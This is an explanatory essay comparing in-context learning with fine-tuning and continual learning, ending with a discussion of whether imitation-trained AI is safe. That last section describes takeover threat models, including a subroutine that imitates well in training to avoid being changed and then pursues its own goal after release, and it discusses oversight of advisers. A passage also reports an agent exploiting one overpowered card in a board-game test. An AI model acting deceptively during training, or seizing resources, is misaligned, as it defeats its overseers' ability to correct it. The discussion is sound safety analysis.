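One dataset, created earlier by Lukas Berglund and colleagues, has 3,600 examples about fictional celebrities. A typical sentence says that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". The test gives the description and asks for the name. With the whole dataset in its prompt, Gemini chose the right name out of four almost every time. After fine-tuning on sentences that put the name first, it was almost never right, although guessing would be right 25% of the time.

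This may be because fine-tuning on these sentences raises the probability of the description given the name, but the loss doesn't reward predicting the name from the description. When the sentence is in the prompt, attention can find the description and read off the name next to it, whichever came first. The score is below chance, rather than at chance, because other celebrities' names did come at the end of their training sentences, and the fine-tuned model always ranked those names higher. The test therefore exaggerates the gap in knowledge between this model and one that guesses.

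The gap between prompting and fine-tuning was smaller on other material. The largest dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles, with nonsense words replacing the real ones. If "gruds" are "abmes" and abmes are "rony", the model should conclude that gruds are rony. Putting articles in the prompt again worked better than fine-tuning for reversals and for such deductions, even though the prompt held only an eighth of the articles. Fine-tuning alone now gave some correct reversals, perhaps because other facts in the articles supported them. When the training data gave only one fact about a category, its parent category, neither method worked well.

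Fine-tuning catches up with prompting when there are more examples. In another test, Gemini had to learn a made-up mathematical operation that, for instance, turns $64^x$ into $x^{64}$. Prompting did better with few examples but hardly improved with more, while fine-tuning kept improving. Model size also matters, as a smaller version of Gemini was worse at some deductions from the prompt than after fine-tuning.

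Lampinen and colleagues then combined prompting with fine-tuning. They had a model rephrase and reverse each training sentence, and infer what each document implied when read alongside all the others. They added these inferences to the training data and fine-tuned on it. This brought fine-tuning close to the accuracy of prompting, and in many cases above it. The inferences contain no new facts, but they make explicit what the original sentences only implied.

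The augmented training worked even better when the researchers split each document into separate sentences. They suggest that a model learns less from a sentence if the preceding text already makes it likely.

### When context takes over from the weights

Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, found a similar effect in pretraining and fine-tuning. Let $\mathcal{I}_k(\rho)$ be the least information about a task that the weights must hold for the average loss to be at most $\rho$, when the model can see $k$ tokens of context. A model with a longer window can always ignore the extra text, so

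$$\mathcal{I}_m(\rho) \le \mathcal{I}_k(\rho) \quad \text{for } m > k$$

This concerns only the minimum that must be stored, and training may store more. Uzunoglu and colleagues pretrained models of 20 to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of books, varying only the length of the context window. Accuracy on questions answered from memory rose until the window reached about 2,000 tokens, then fell. Part of the fall may have occurred because the test questions were much shorter than the longest training windows.

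In the fine-tuning experiment, every exam question came with eight documents, and the researchers varied how many were from the question's field. Qwen3 models trained with more relevant documents did better on new questions that came with helpful documents, but worse on questions that came with none or with documents that supported a wrong answer. Updating only the feed-forward layers preserved more accuracy without documents, while updating only the attention layers made the models rely more on the documents.

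The researchers also trained tiny transformers on simple rules, varying the number of demonstrations per prompt. On bit and string operations, models trained with more demonstrations were less accurate when the test demonstrations followed a wrong rule. The number made no difference for arithmetic modulo 10, and only the longest prompts made a difference for a letter-shifting cipher. Demonstrations seem to displace stored knowledge mainly when they offer an easier solution than storing the rule. Following the prompt's rule instead of the trained one counts as an error here, but it counted as a sign of task learning in the flipped-label tests.

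### A language from a grammar book

In 2024, Tanzer and colleagues reported that models could translate Kalamang, a newly documented language absent from their training text, after reading a 500-page grammar book in the prompt. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested which part of the book made this possible. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the book's translated example sentences and its grammar explanations separately. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference translation in words and short strings of letters.

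| Material in the prompt | Tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples and word pairs from the book | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Example sentences, plain | 15,600 | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| Example sentences with glosses | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Word list only | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |

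Aycock and colleagues conclude that almost all the benefit comes from the examples. The explanations alone scored lower than a word list, and a prompt with only about 800 tokens of example sentences scored 38.9 on translation into Kalamang, higher than a prompt with the whole book. But adding glosses, which label each part of a word with its meaning or grammatical role, raised the score into Kalamang by 7 points. Gemini may therefore have been able to use grammar when it was attached to an example, although the gain could also have come from the glosses showing what each word means.

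Models could also learn the same material through fine-tuning. A translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the book's sentences, came within 0.2 points of Gemini with the book in its prompt when translating into Kalamang. Combining fine-tuning with glossed examples in the prompt worked best for Llama 3.1 8B. Translating into English, it scored 24.7 with the examples alone, 23.0 with fine-tuning alone, and 33.1 with both.

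These results come from 2024 models and a test of only 100 sentences. Translation from examples also draws on what a model learned about other languages in training, so success doesn't mean it learned Kalamang from scratch.

### Manuals and laws that nobody had written before

For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write or adapt 500 bodies of material that models were unlikely to have seen, such as the legal system of a fictional country. The benchmark's 1,899 tasks require the model to apply this material. Without it, the one model tested this way solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With it, the best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%, and the average across the ten was 17.2%. Tasks that required finding a pattern in data were harder than tasks that supplied the rules.

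These percentages understate how much the models picked up, because a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every requirement, and tasks average about 17 requirements. A model that met each of 17 independent requirements 92% of the time would solve only 24% of the tasks. In one task, Gemini 3 Pro had to plan a drone delivery from a software manual. It correctly refused to call a function that wasn't in the manual, but left out a mandatory request for airspace. About a third of GPT-5.1's failed answers also contained formatting errors, which may have little to do with learning.

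The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do much better. Reorganising the material doesn't seem to help much. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that twelve existing methods gave limited gains over putting the full context in the prompt.

CL-bench depends on experts' judgement of what a model can't have seen in training. Training a model only on text from before a fixed date would remove most of the doubt about what it has seen. If the text ended in 1930, a programming manual in the prompt would have to be new to the model. However, the model would have far less training text, so a failure might reflect its general weakness rather than a limit on learning from context.

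### Working out the rules of a game

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can get the information for itself. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score depends on the square of the ratio of a person's action count to the model's, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. A model that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets 1% for that level. At the launch in March 2026, people could solve every game, and all the leading models scored below 1%.

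Scores on ARC-AGI-3 then rose quickly. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and Claude Opus 5 later reached 30.2%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% in the better of two setups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that, at its highest reasoning setting, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

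Keeping a model's earlier reasoning in context makes a large difference to its score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% when the test software discarded its reasoning after every action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports 38.3% for the same model when the software kept the reasoning and summarised old context. Astra scored 99.9% with its internal reasoning preserved, but its best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only notes it wrote itself. The weights were the same in each comparison, so the gains came from information in the context.

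The improvement from one model to the next is harder to interpret, because Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public and may have trained it on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before making a move, so it must have recognised them. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8.

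Learning and prior knowledge are even harder to separate in results from professional work. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task. In November 2026, the evaluator METR put the time horizons of public models at up to 27 hours, meaning they complete about half of the tasks that take skilled people that long.

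An agent doing such work has to use what it finds along the way, such as an error message or the result of an experiment. But a model with a lot of prior knowledge about machine learning may choose a good first experiment and need to learn little from the result. Rerunning the agents with their results withheld, or replaced by results from another run, would show how much the agents depend on those results. Kwon and colleagues' test with false rewards worked this way.

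### Notes between runs

When a run ends or its context fills up, an agent with fixed weights keeps only what is stored outside the model, usually in text files that it can read next time. The research group Epoch AI tests how well this works with *Earthborne Rangers*, a little-known board game. One playthrough takes an experienced player two to four hours. The model plays ten times and may write notes. Its final score is the better of its last two playthroughs, out of 21 objectives.

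In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* found little evidence that models learned from experience. To separate learning from general skill, the group later compared each model's score in a longer run with its score in a run of only two playthroughs. At first, models scored about the same or worse in the longer run. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that by October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the longer run in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. Raising the number of playthroughs from 10 to 18 had little further effect.

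An outside audit of the July version found that agents' notes contained contradictions and were filled with anecdotes instead of strategy. Notes can pass on a simple trick very well, however. In *EBR-bench update*, Ou and Yen (2026) report that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Epoch AI has since banned the card because it let players skip much of the strategy the test was meant to measure.

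Notes also lose information. On Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, which ranks systems on sequences of related tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average reward of 0.196 with its history in the context and 0.132 with a notepad. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 0.189 and 0.104. With Mem0, a separate memory system, GPT-5.4 had a lower reward (0.148) than with the plain history, but a larger gain from experience (0.224 against 0.189).

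Keeping more history in context doesn't always help, though. In the board game, Epoch AI compared summarising the context at 250,000 tokens with waiting until the window was almost full. Summarising earlier raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9.

### Turning a prompt into a weight change

A model can also be trained briefly on the examples in its prompt before it answers, a method called test-time training. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues (2024) used it on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured input and output grids and must produce the output for a new input. They held out each pair in turn as a practice question, with the other pairs as examples, and made more practice questions by rotating and flipping the grids. They trained a small set of extra weights on these questions and discarded the weights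 after the model answered the real question.

An 8-billion-parameter model solved 53% of the public validation puzzles this way, and its accuracy was up to six times that of fine-tuned models without this step. On difficult language tasks with ten examples each, the method raised accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8%. These gains from gradient steps on the examples suggest that the forward pass had missed useful information in them, so these models fell well short of the best possible in-context learner. Newer models need the extra training less. Claude Opus 5 scores 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, although its developers may have already trained some of the necessary skills into its weights.

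Context distillation instead trains a model to behave as if a particular text were still in its prompt. Let $c$ be the text, for instance a product manual, $x$ a question about it and $y$ an answer. The original model, with weights $\theta$, answers with the manual in view. Training then adjusts a copy with weights $\theta_c$, which doesn't see the manual, to give the same answers:

$$\min_{\theta_c}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x, c)\,\big\|\,p_{\theta_c}(y \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

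The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when the copy's answers match exactly. The method needs many questions about each text and a separate training run for each text, which can take minutes.

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a second network, a hypernetwork, to predict the resulting weight change directly.

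1. The language model reads the document once, and the hypernetwork receives its activations from every layer.
2. For each layer, the hypernetwork outputs two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$.
3. The language model answers later questions with $W + \alpha BA$ in place of an original weight matrix $W$, where $\alpha$ is a learned scale, and without the document.

This form of weight change, called LoRA, is compact. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, thin matrices of rank 8 contain 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Training the hypernetwork on many documents is the outer loop of a meta-learner, and the hypernetwork's single pass over a new document is the inner loop. The weight change it produces has to work for every question about the document, whereas the one in Dherin and colleagues' identity differs for each token.

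On a standard reading test, a 2-billion-parameter model with such an adapter reached 82.5% of the score it got with the text in its prompt, and making the adapter took less than a second. On 100 samples from that test, Doc-to-LoRA reached 86.6% of the in-prompt score, while ordinary context distillation with 100 practice questions reached 65.0% and took over ten minutes per text. In a simpler test, finding a number hidden in a long document, the method remained almost perfect at 40,000 tokens, although the language model's own window is 8,000 tokens and the hypernetwork had trained on documents of at most 256. The memory needed to answer stayed under 50 megabytes, compared with more than 12 gigabytes for a 128,000-token document in the prompt.

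This training teaches the model to reproduce the answers it gives when the document is in its prompt. It can make what the model learned from the prompt last, but it doesn't train the model to understand the document any better. Test-time training doesn't have this limit, because it trains on the correct answers. Charakorn and colleagues also suggest that their hypernetwork may rely on later questions being about the stored document. The adapter's rank also grows by 8 for each chunk of about 8,000 tokens, so a model that stored everything it read would eventually need a way to merge what it had learned.

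## Whether an imitation-trained model can keep learning

Notes, adapters and long contexts let a model carry some of what it has learned from one task to the next. In March 2026, Steven Byrnes argued that none of them can replace the kind of learning that turns a teenager into a leading expert over twenty years. He also argued that a model with fixed weights can't acquire this ability to learn by imitating someone who has it. He warned readers not to infer from this that language models are weak or could never lead to superintelligence.

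### What a frozen copy would have to do

Byrnes's standard examples of continual learning are AlphaZero, which improves over millions of games against itself, and a person who takes up a new career. Such learners gain new ways of understanding a subject as well as new facts, build on what they have already learned, and discover things that nobody has shown them. A program that stores a user's favourite colour in a database doesn't qualify, and in his view neither does Doc-to-LoRA.

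Byrnes imagines training a transformer to predict the next move of a deep Q-network, a neural network trained by Q-learning, as it learns the Atari game Breakout. The training data covers a million steps, over which the network improves from random play. The developers then fix the transformer's weights and let it continue playing alone. Byrnes doesn't expect it to keep improving over the next ten million moves until it finds strategies the network never used, even if its context could hold all those moves.

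In the experiment, the teacher improved because a program kept changing its weights. The transformer's own training is over, so to imitate this improvement it would have to use its activations both to represent the teacher's changing knowledge and to work out the effect of millions of updates.

An ideal imitator could keep learning as its teacher does. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical predictor that considers every computable program and favours shorter ones, would eventually find the teacher's deep Q-learning program and run it. But no real computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. Training a transformer searches only among transformers, so at best it finds the one whose forward pass best matches the teacher's behaviour.

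Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to get the result of millions of learning steps is to carry them out, using code that changes weights. If developers add such code, the system may well keep learning, but its improvement comes from the new code, not from imitation. His argument therefore doesn't apply to a model that is trained further while in use.

Byrnes had earlier proposed a chess version of the truncated-teacher test. AlphaZero trains until it reaches an Elo rating of 2500, about the level of a grandmaster, and then stops. A transformer trains on the full record of that improvement and must then keep improving to 3500 with its weights fixed. A player rated 1000 points above an opponent should win about 99.7% of the available points. Byrnes is confident that the transformer would fail, but nobody has run the test.

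### How many steps fit in a forward pass

The argument is based on the order in which a transformer computes. At layer 4, the computation for a token can use the results for earlier tokens up to layer 3, but nothing from their later layers. So however long the text is, a chain of calculations that each depend on the previous one can't pass through more layers than the network has. If each layer performs one step of gradient descent, as in von Oswald's construction, a model with GPT-3's 96 layers can take 96 steps. A longer context adds examples to each step without adding steps.

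One of Byrnes's readers put this as a general rule: a transformer of depth $D$ can carry out on the order of $D$ learning steps. The rule holds for a network that simulates the steps one after another, but some learning procedures have shortcuts. A coin predictor can count a thousand tosses at once instead of updating a thousand times. In linear regression, the error in the weights after $T$ steps of gradient descent is

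$$e_T = (I - \eta A)^T e_0$$

where $A$ is the average of $x_ix_i^\top$ over the examples, $\eta$ is the step size and $e_0$ is the initial error. Squaring the matrix $I - \eta A$ ten times in a row gives the result of 1,024 steps. Fu's 12-layer transformer must have found some shortcut too, since some of its layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. There is no known shortcut of this kind for training a deep network, where each update depends on the last in a complicated way.

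William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this limit precise in 2023. They proved that constant-depth threshold circuits can simulate any transformer that has a fixed number of layers and whose numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length. A threshold gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. The circuits may get wider for longer inputs, but not deeper. The problems they can solve form a class called TC⁰, and most complexity theorists believe that many easy problems lie outside it.

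One such problem is to track five cups through a long list of rearrangements and report where each one ends up. If the usual conjectures are true, no transformer of fixed depth can do this for lists of every length. The theorem is less restrictive for lists of realistic length, because a network can combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes only ten rounds for 1,024 rearrangements. The theorem alone therefore doesn't rule out any particular finite task for a model with a hundred layers.

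Chain of thought removes the limit on depth. A model that writes down the position of the cups after each move needs to read only the last line and the next move. In a second paper, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a logarithmic number of written steps adds little. They also proved that a polynomial number lets slightly modified transformers solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

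A recurrent network whose updates can't run in parallel also gets one more sequential step with each token. But Merrill, Jackson Petty and Sabharwal showed in 2024 that Mamba, the architecture Beaussant and Mounsif used to fit longer learning histories into the context, has the same theoretical limit as a transformer.

Writing passes on little information per token, though. GPT-3 chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so a token can carry less than 16 bits from the last layer of one pass to the first layer of the next, while the vector it replaces has 12,288 entries.

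Byrnes says that 10,000 forward passes with chain of thought wouldn't change his conclusion. Complexity theory doesn't support him here, and he accepts that a model could in principle simulate any computer by writing out each step. But he objects that the model wouldn't understand what the simulated computer was doing.

### Linear algebra from a textbook

Byrnes imagines a language model whose developers removed linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from the training text. They then put several linear algebra textbooks in the model's context. He predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books, or develop the subject further.

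Ideas in linear algebra build on one another. Eigenvectors make no sense without matrix multiplication, which makes no sense without matrices, and a typical textbook sentence connects several such terms. The model must make enough sense of all this in one forward pass to write a useful token. Its weights don't change between tokens, so for the next one it has to interpret the books again, along with its own notes. A student who studies the same books for several weeks changes as she reads. Byrnes points out that sending her finished notes back to her earlier self wouldn't save much time, because the earlier self would still have to learn the subject.

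This underrates what a model can do with a definition and somewhere to write. Suppose it knows arithmetic and reads the rule for multiplying a matrix by a vector. For

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

it can write $2\times1+1\times1=3$, then do the same for the second row. It can then look up the definition of an eigenvector and notice that $(3,3)$ is three times $(1,1)$. Each step requires one definition and a few numbers, and no single pass has to contain the whole subject. It is less clear that a model could work this way when it has to decide which question is worth asking, since that seems to require many of the ideas at once.

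Nobody has run the experiment. It would be difficult because modern physics, statistics and computing all use linear algebra, and removing all of it from the training data might leave a weak model. Models trained only on old text have the same problem. A useful control would be to train a copy of the model on the same textbooks that the original reads in context. If the copy then answered the hard questions and the original didn't, the result would support Byrnes. If both failed, we would learn little about the difference between weights and context.

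### Replies to Byrnes

Several readers objected that the limit comes from the transformer, not from imitation. A transformer has the same number of layers whether its weights come from imitation, RL or are set by hand. A network with a large enough recurrent state might escape the limit and could still be trained by imitation. Byrnes agrees that a hidden state with a billion entries could in principle stand in for the billion weights of another learner, but he doubts that training would ever produce such a solution or that anyone could afford to run it.

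He also accepts that his argument is broader than his original claim. If it is correct, no outer training loop, including RL, can teach a frozen model to learn in this way, so the case against imitation is no stronger than the case against meta-learning in general.

Another reply is that written tokens and their cached activations can serve the same purpose as new weights. A transformer stores the keys and values of earlier tokens and retrieves information from them when it processes later ones. A model could write an explanation of what a matrix is, and its early layers could turn that text into a representation that the model then uses much as it would use knowledge in its weights. Byrnes answers that the model's explanation is only a longer textbook. He thinks no text could explain eigenvectors within one forward pass to a model that has never encountered linear algebra.

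Both sides describe the architecture correctly but disagree about how much an early layer can get from a well-written sentence. Models can clearly use a single new word or category defined in the prompt, as GPT-3 did with "Gigamuru". Using fifty definitions, each of which depends on earlier ones, is much harder, and the tests with grammar books and invented legal systems don't show whether models can do it.

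The reader who proposed this accepted that current models are bad at it, but thought RL could train the skill. A model might learn to write explanations that suit its own early layers, to notice when it has failed to understand a passage, and to try a different explanation. As tasks get longer, a model that learns during the task should earn more reward. LaMer, a small example of such training, taught a model to use early attempts to prepare for later ones. Byrnes's general answer still applies: RL can improve what a frozen model does with its context, but the model must then reproduce a long learning process without changing its weights. This is a prediction about how far the training can go, and the narrow results so far are compatible with it.

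A model might also imitate an update rule and apply it repeatedly. Most RL algorithms repeat one short rule, so a model that learned the rule from brief records could perhaps keep using it for much longer. The small network that imitated UCB did this on a modest scale. Byrnes points out that AlphaZero's rule acts on a much larger system. Each move involves thousands of queries to a network of about 30 million parameters, and training continues for about 50 million games. If a frozen model wrote out all those parameters after every game, at one token each, it would need $1.5\times10^{15}$ tokens, or 5,000 times the number used to pretrain GPT-3. Readers replied that a rough approximation of the rule would be enough if it kept improving. Neither side has shown how rough it could be.

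Gwern described a way for a language model to teach itself Go that takes less computation. A board and an estimated value for each of its 361 points take up several hundred tokens, so a 200,000-token context can hold about 200 boards, enough for the 14 most promising moves and 14 replies to each. The model uses the later positions to correct its estimates for the first one, then trains on the corrected estimates. Byrnes had little objection, because the training step changes the weights, which in his terms makes this another continual learning algorithm rather than a frozen model that imitates one.

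The last reply is that a broadly trained model may not need to learn much more. AI research already has well-developed concepts and many simple ideas that nobody has tried, so a model might automate it without inventing a new field. Byrnes agrees that a model can do much demanding work with little new learning. He compares the model to a person who has read two billion lines of code, which would take a century of reading day and night. He thinks such a person could do an eight-hour programming task by combining things they already knew.

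A reader objected that ten years ago the same argument would have seemed to rule out those eight-hour tasks, because a programmer has to learn an unfamiliar codebase to do them. Byrnes's answer protects his claim but makes it harder to test, because if success always counts as a new combination of old knowledge, no result on ordinary work can count against him. The linear algebra experiment avoids this problem because it specifies in advance which concepts the model lacks.

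### New mathematics and old concepts

Byrnes also cited observations about the models of the time. Companies were spending billions of dollars a year on pretraining data. People doing very original work reported that models fell back on familiar ideas, and models had trouble with private codebases full of unusual, interlocking details. Mathematicians seemed to agree that models had not supplied useful new concepts. The spending shows that knowledge in the weights is valuable, but not that context can't add to it. The other observations quickly became outdated.

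In October 2026, OpenAI released AI-written papers on 372 open mathematical problems. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models. djbinder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people with a lot of help from them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

Counterexamples made up only 21% of the results in OpenAI's release, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), so they don't explain the wave of AI mathematics. Models trained largely on human text can therefore produce important proofs that no human had found. Byrnes's observations don't mean that such models only repeat what they have read.

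His main claim is about where the model gets its concepts, and a finished proof doesn't show that. The model may have combined ideas stored in its weights, or developed a new idea during the attempt and then built on it. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite trick of his, replacing a manifold (a curved space) with an object from another branch of mathematics, in OpenAI's solutions to two almost unrelated problems. Sauer called the solutions deeply creative, and mathematicians also make progress by using old tricks in unexpected places. But in both cases at least one central concept was already in the literature.

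thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that a single model produced the results, mostly from one prompt, with an average of three hours' worth of computing per solution. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens. A model could learn from its failed approaches in a few hours, but such short attempts are a poor test of learning that builds up over months.

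A human also contributed to the Riemann proof. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, including some he said he couldn't yet explain well.

Full transcripts would help researchers find where the model learned. They could look for a concept that the model defined for itself and later relied on, delete the passages that discuss it, and see whether the model could still complete the proof. But OpenAI released prompts for only ten of the problems, along with compressed summaries of the model's attempts.

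New proofs can also become training data, so a series of models could keep learning even if each one is frozen. Byrnes counts that as real continual learning because code updates the weights, but he doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful concepts and train them into its own weights. When a reader pointed to a successful mathematics system, he replied that it relied on Lean, a proof checker, to identify valid arguments, whereas people developed mathematics for centuries without such a tool.

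### Would a faithful imitator be safe?

If imitation could reproduce human learning, it might offer a safer route to very capable AI. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let humanity die out if they had that control. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be an obviously bad imitation, and imitators are trained to be indistinguishable from humans.

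Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments for the opposite view. Most involve a dangerous form of mesa-optimisation, in which part of the network pursues its own aims. In one, a subroutine that chooses where the network directs its attention concludes that it could predict better if it took over the world's resources. They reply that the subroutine has only observed its choices affecting the current computation. A world model limited to that computation explains all of these observations, and is simpler than one in which the subroutine's choices also affect the Earth.

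In another, the subroutine imitates well during training so that training won't change it, then pursues its own goal after release. Cohen and Hutter answer that some other part of the network must be doing the imitation. The subroutine only approves that part's output, which a fixed "yes" could do equally well, so training should gradually replace the subroutine. They admit this reply depends on the architecture and is weaker if the two parts share weights.

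Cohen and Hutter's replies to the other arguments are simpler. An imitator that continues a story about an AI taking over the world will write a plan that a human author could invent, and human authors don't know how to take over the world. If it simulates a person making a plan, the plan has no effect unless something carries it out. Human behaviour is also easy to distinguish from the ruthlessly optimal pursuit of a goal, so an imitator is unlikely to confuse them. The last argument is that the imitator might come to model its data as generated by intelligent beings in another universe. They reply that a simpler hypothesis without those beings explains the data equally well.

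The central argument is most convincing for one imitated person in familiar circumstances. A million fast copies working together could have powers that no individual has had, even if each copy behaved like a normal human. The argument also doesn't cover today's leading language models, which have been trained with a great deal of RL. Cohen and Hutter consider RL agents that plan over the long term much more dangerous than imitators.

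Cole Wyeth has proposed an alignment method that relies on their conclusion. A trusted person, the principal, receives advice from an AI only slightly smarter than they are, under rules meant to ensure that the advice can't be expected to do harm. An imitator then learns to act as the person and adviser do together, takes over as the principal, and gets a slightly smarter adviser. Repeating this would raise intelligence while preserving the original person's values.

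Wyeth gives an example of how to treat advice with suspicion. You can accept \$6 or take a gamble that draws one of ten numbers at random and pays \$10 if the number has a certain property. You can't work out which numbers have the property, but you can check an adviser's proofs. If the adviser proves that seven numbers have it, the gamble is worth at least \$7 and you should take it. If the adviser proves this for only five, you should assume the other five lack the property and keep the \$6, because the adviser may have chosen what to reveal.

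Byrnes thinks the imitation step ruins the plan. The person can spend months learning about an unfamiliar problem, but a pure imitator captures only what they could do at the time, so each round loses the most important ability, which is to keep learning. If Wyeth restores it by adding another form of open-ended learning, the system is no longer a pure imitator and Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't apply to it. Byrnes gives the example of a Pac-Man agent that imitates players who are kind to the ghosts. If it then keeps learning from the game's score, it will soon stop being kind.

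One of Wyeth's answers was that imitators should gain the ability to handle new situations at about the same time as other AI systems, and that systems without this ability pose much less risk. Byrnes replied that other systems could gain the ability when imitators don't. For example, if nobody had ever played Go, an imitator would have nothing to copy, but AlphaZero could still learn the game. Wyeth also said that the plan would remain useful without the imitation step, although it might stop working beyond a certain level of intelligence.

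Wyeth mainly answered that the system would learn only by imitation, but with better algorithms that could imitate a person faithfully for longer, including how that person learns. Such a system might change its weights during use, following an update rule learned from human behaviour. Byrnes granted that this could work in principle if developers started with a family of learning algorithms that included the human one and used imitation to find the right member.

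This version avoids the limit on depth, because the weights change. It also keeps some of the safety argument, since the model is still trained to imitate human behaviour. But it needs data on how people change over months of study, and ordinary text records little of that. Small errors in the learned update rule could also add up, much as small errors make a cloned policy drift from its demonstrator.

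Byrnes asked why anyone with such an imitator would need the advisers, since developers could run a million copies at a hundred times human speed and have them work on AI safety. Wyeth answered that an imitation might not stay faithful for a simulated thousand years, and that nobody knows what faithful would mean over that span, because no human has lived that long. Wyeth added that fast copies would be expensive compared with other AI systems and wouldn't provide a way to exceed human intelligence.

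Wyeth has since come to doubt, for a different reason, that the plan is workable as it stands. It requires an adviser that is only slightly smarter than the principal. Limiting the adviser's computation during use may not ensure this, because a language model can do much of its reasoning during pretraining.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that methods for continual learning in the weights may be closer than most people think, and that this would affect alignment research that assumes frozen weights. Byrnes had raised a related problem with Wyeth's plan, which depends on measuring how capable each adviser is. A test of a frozen model's hacking skills can show roughly what that model can do. If the model keeps learning, developers can't know how good it will become at hacking until it has studied the subject for a long time, and by then it may already be in use.
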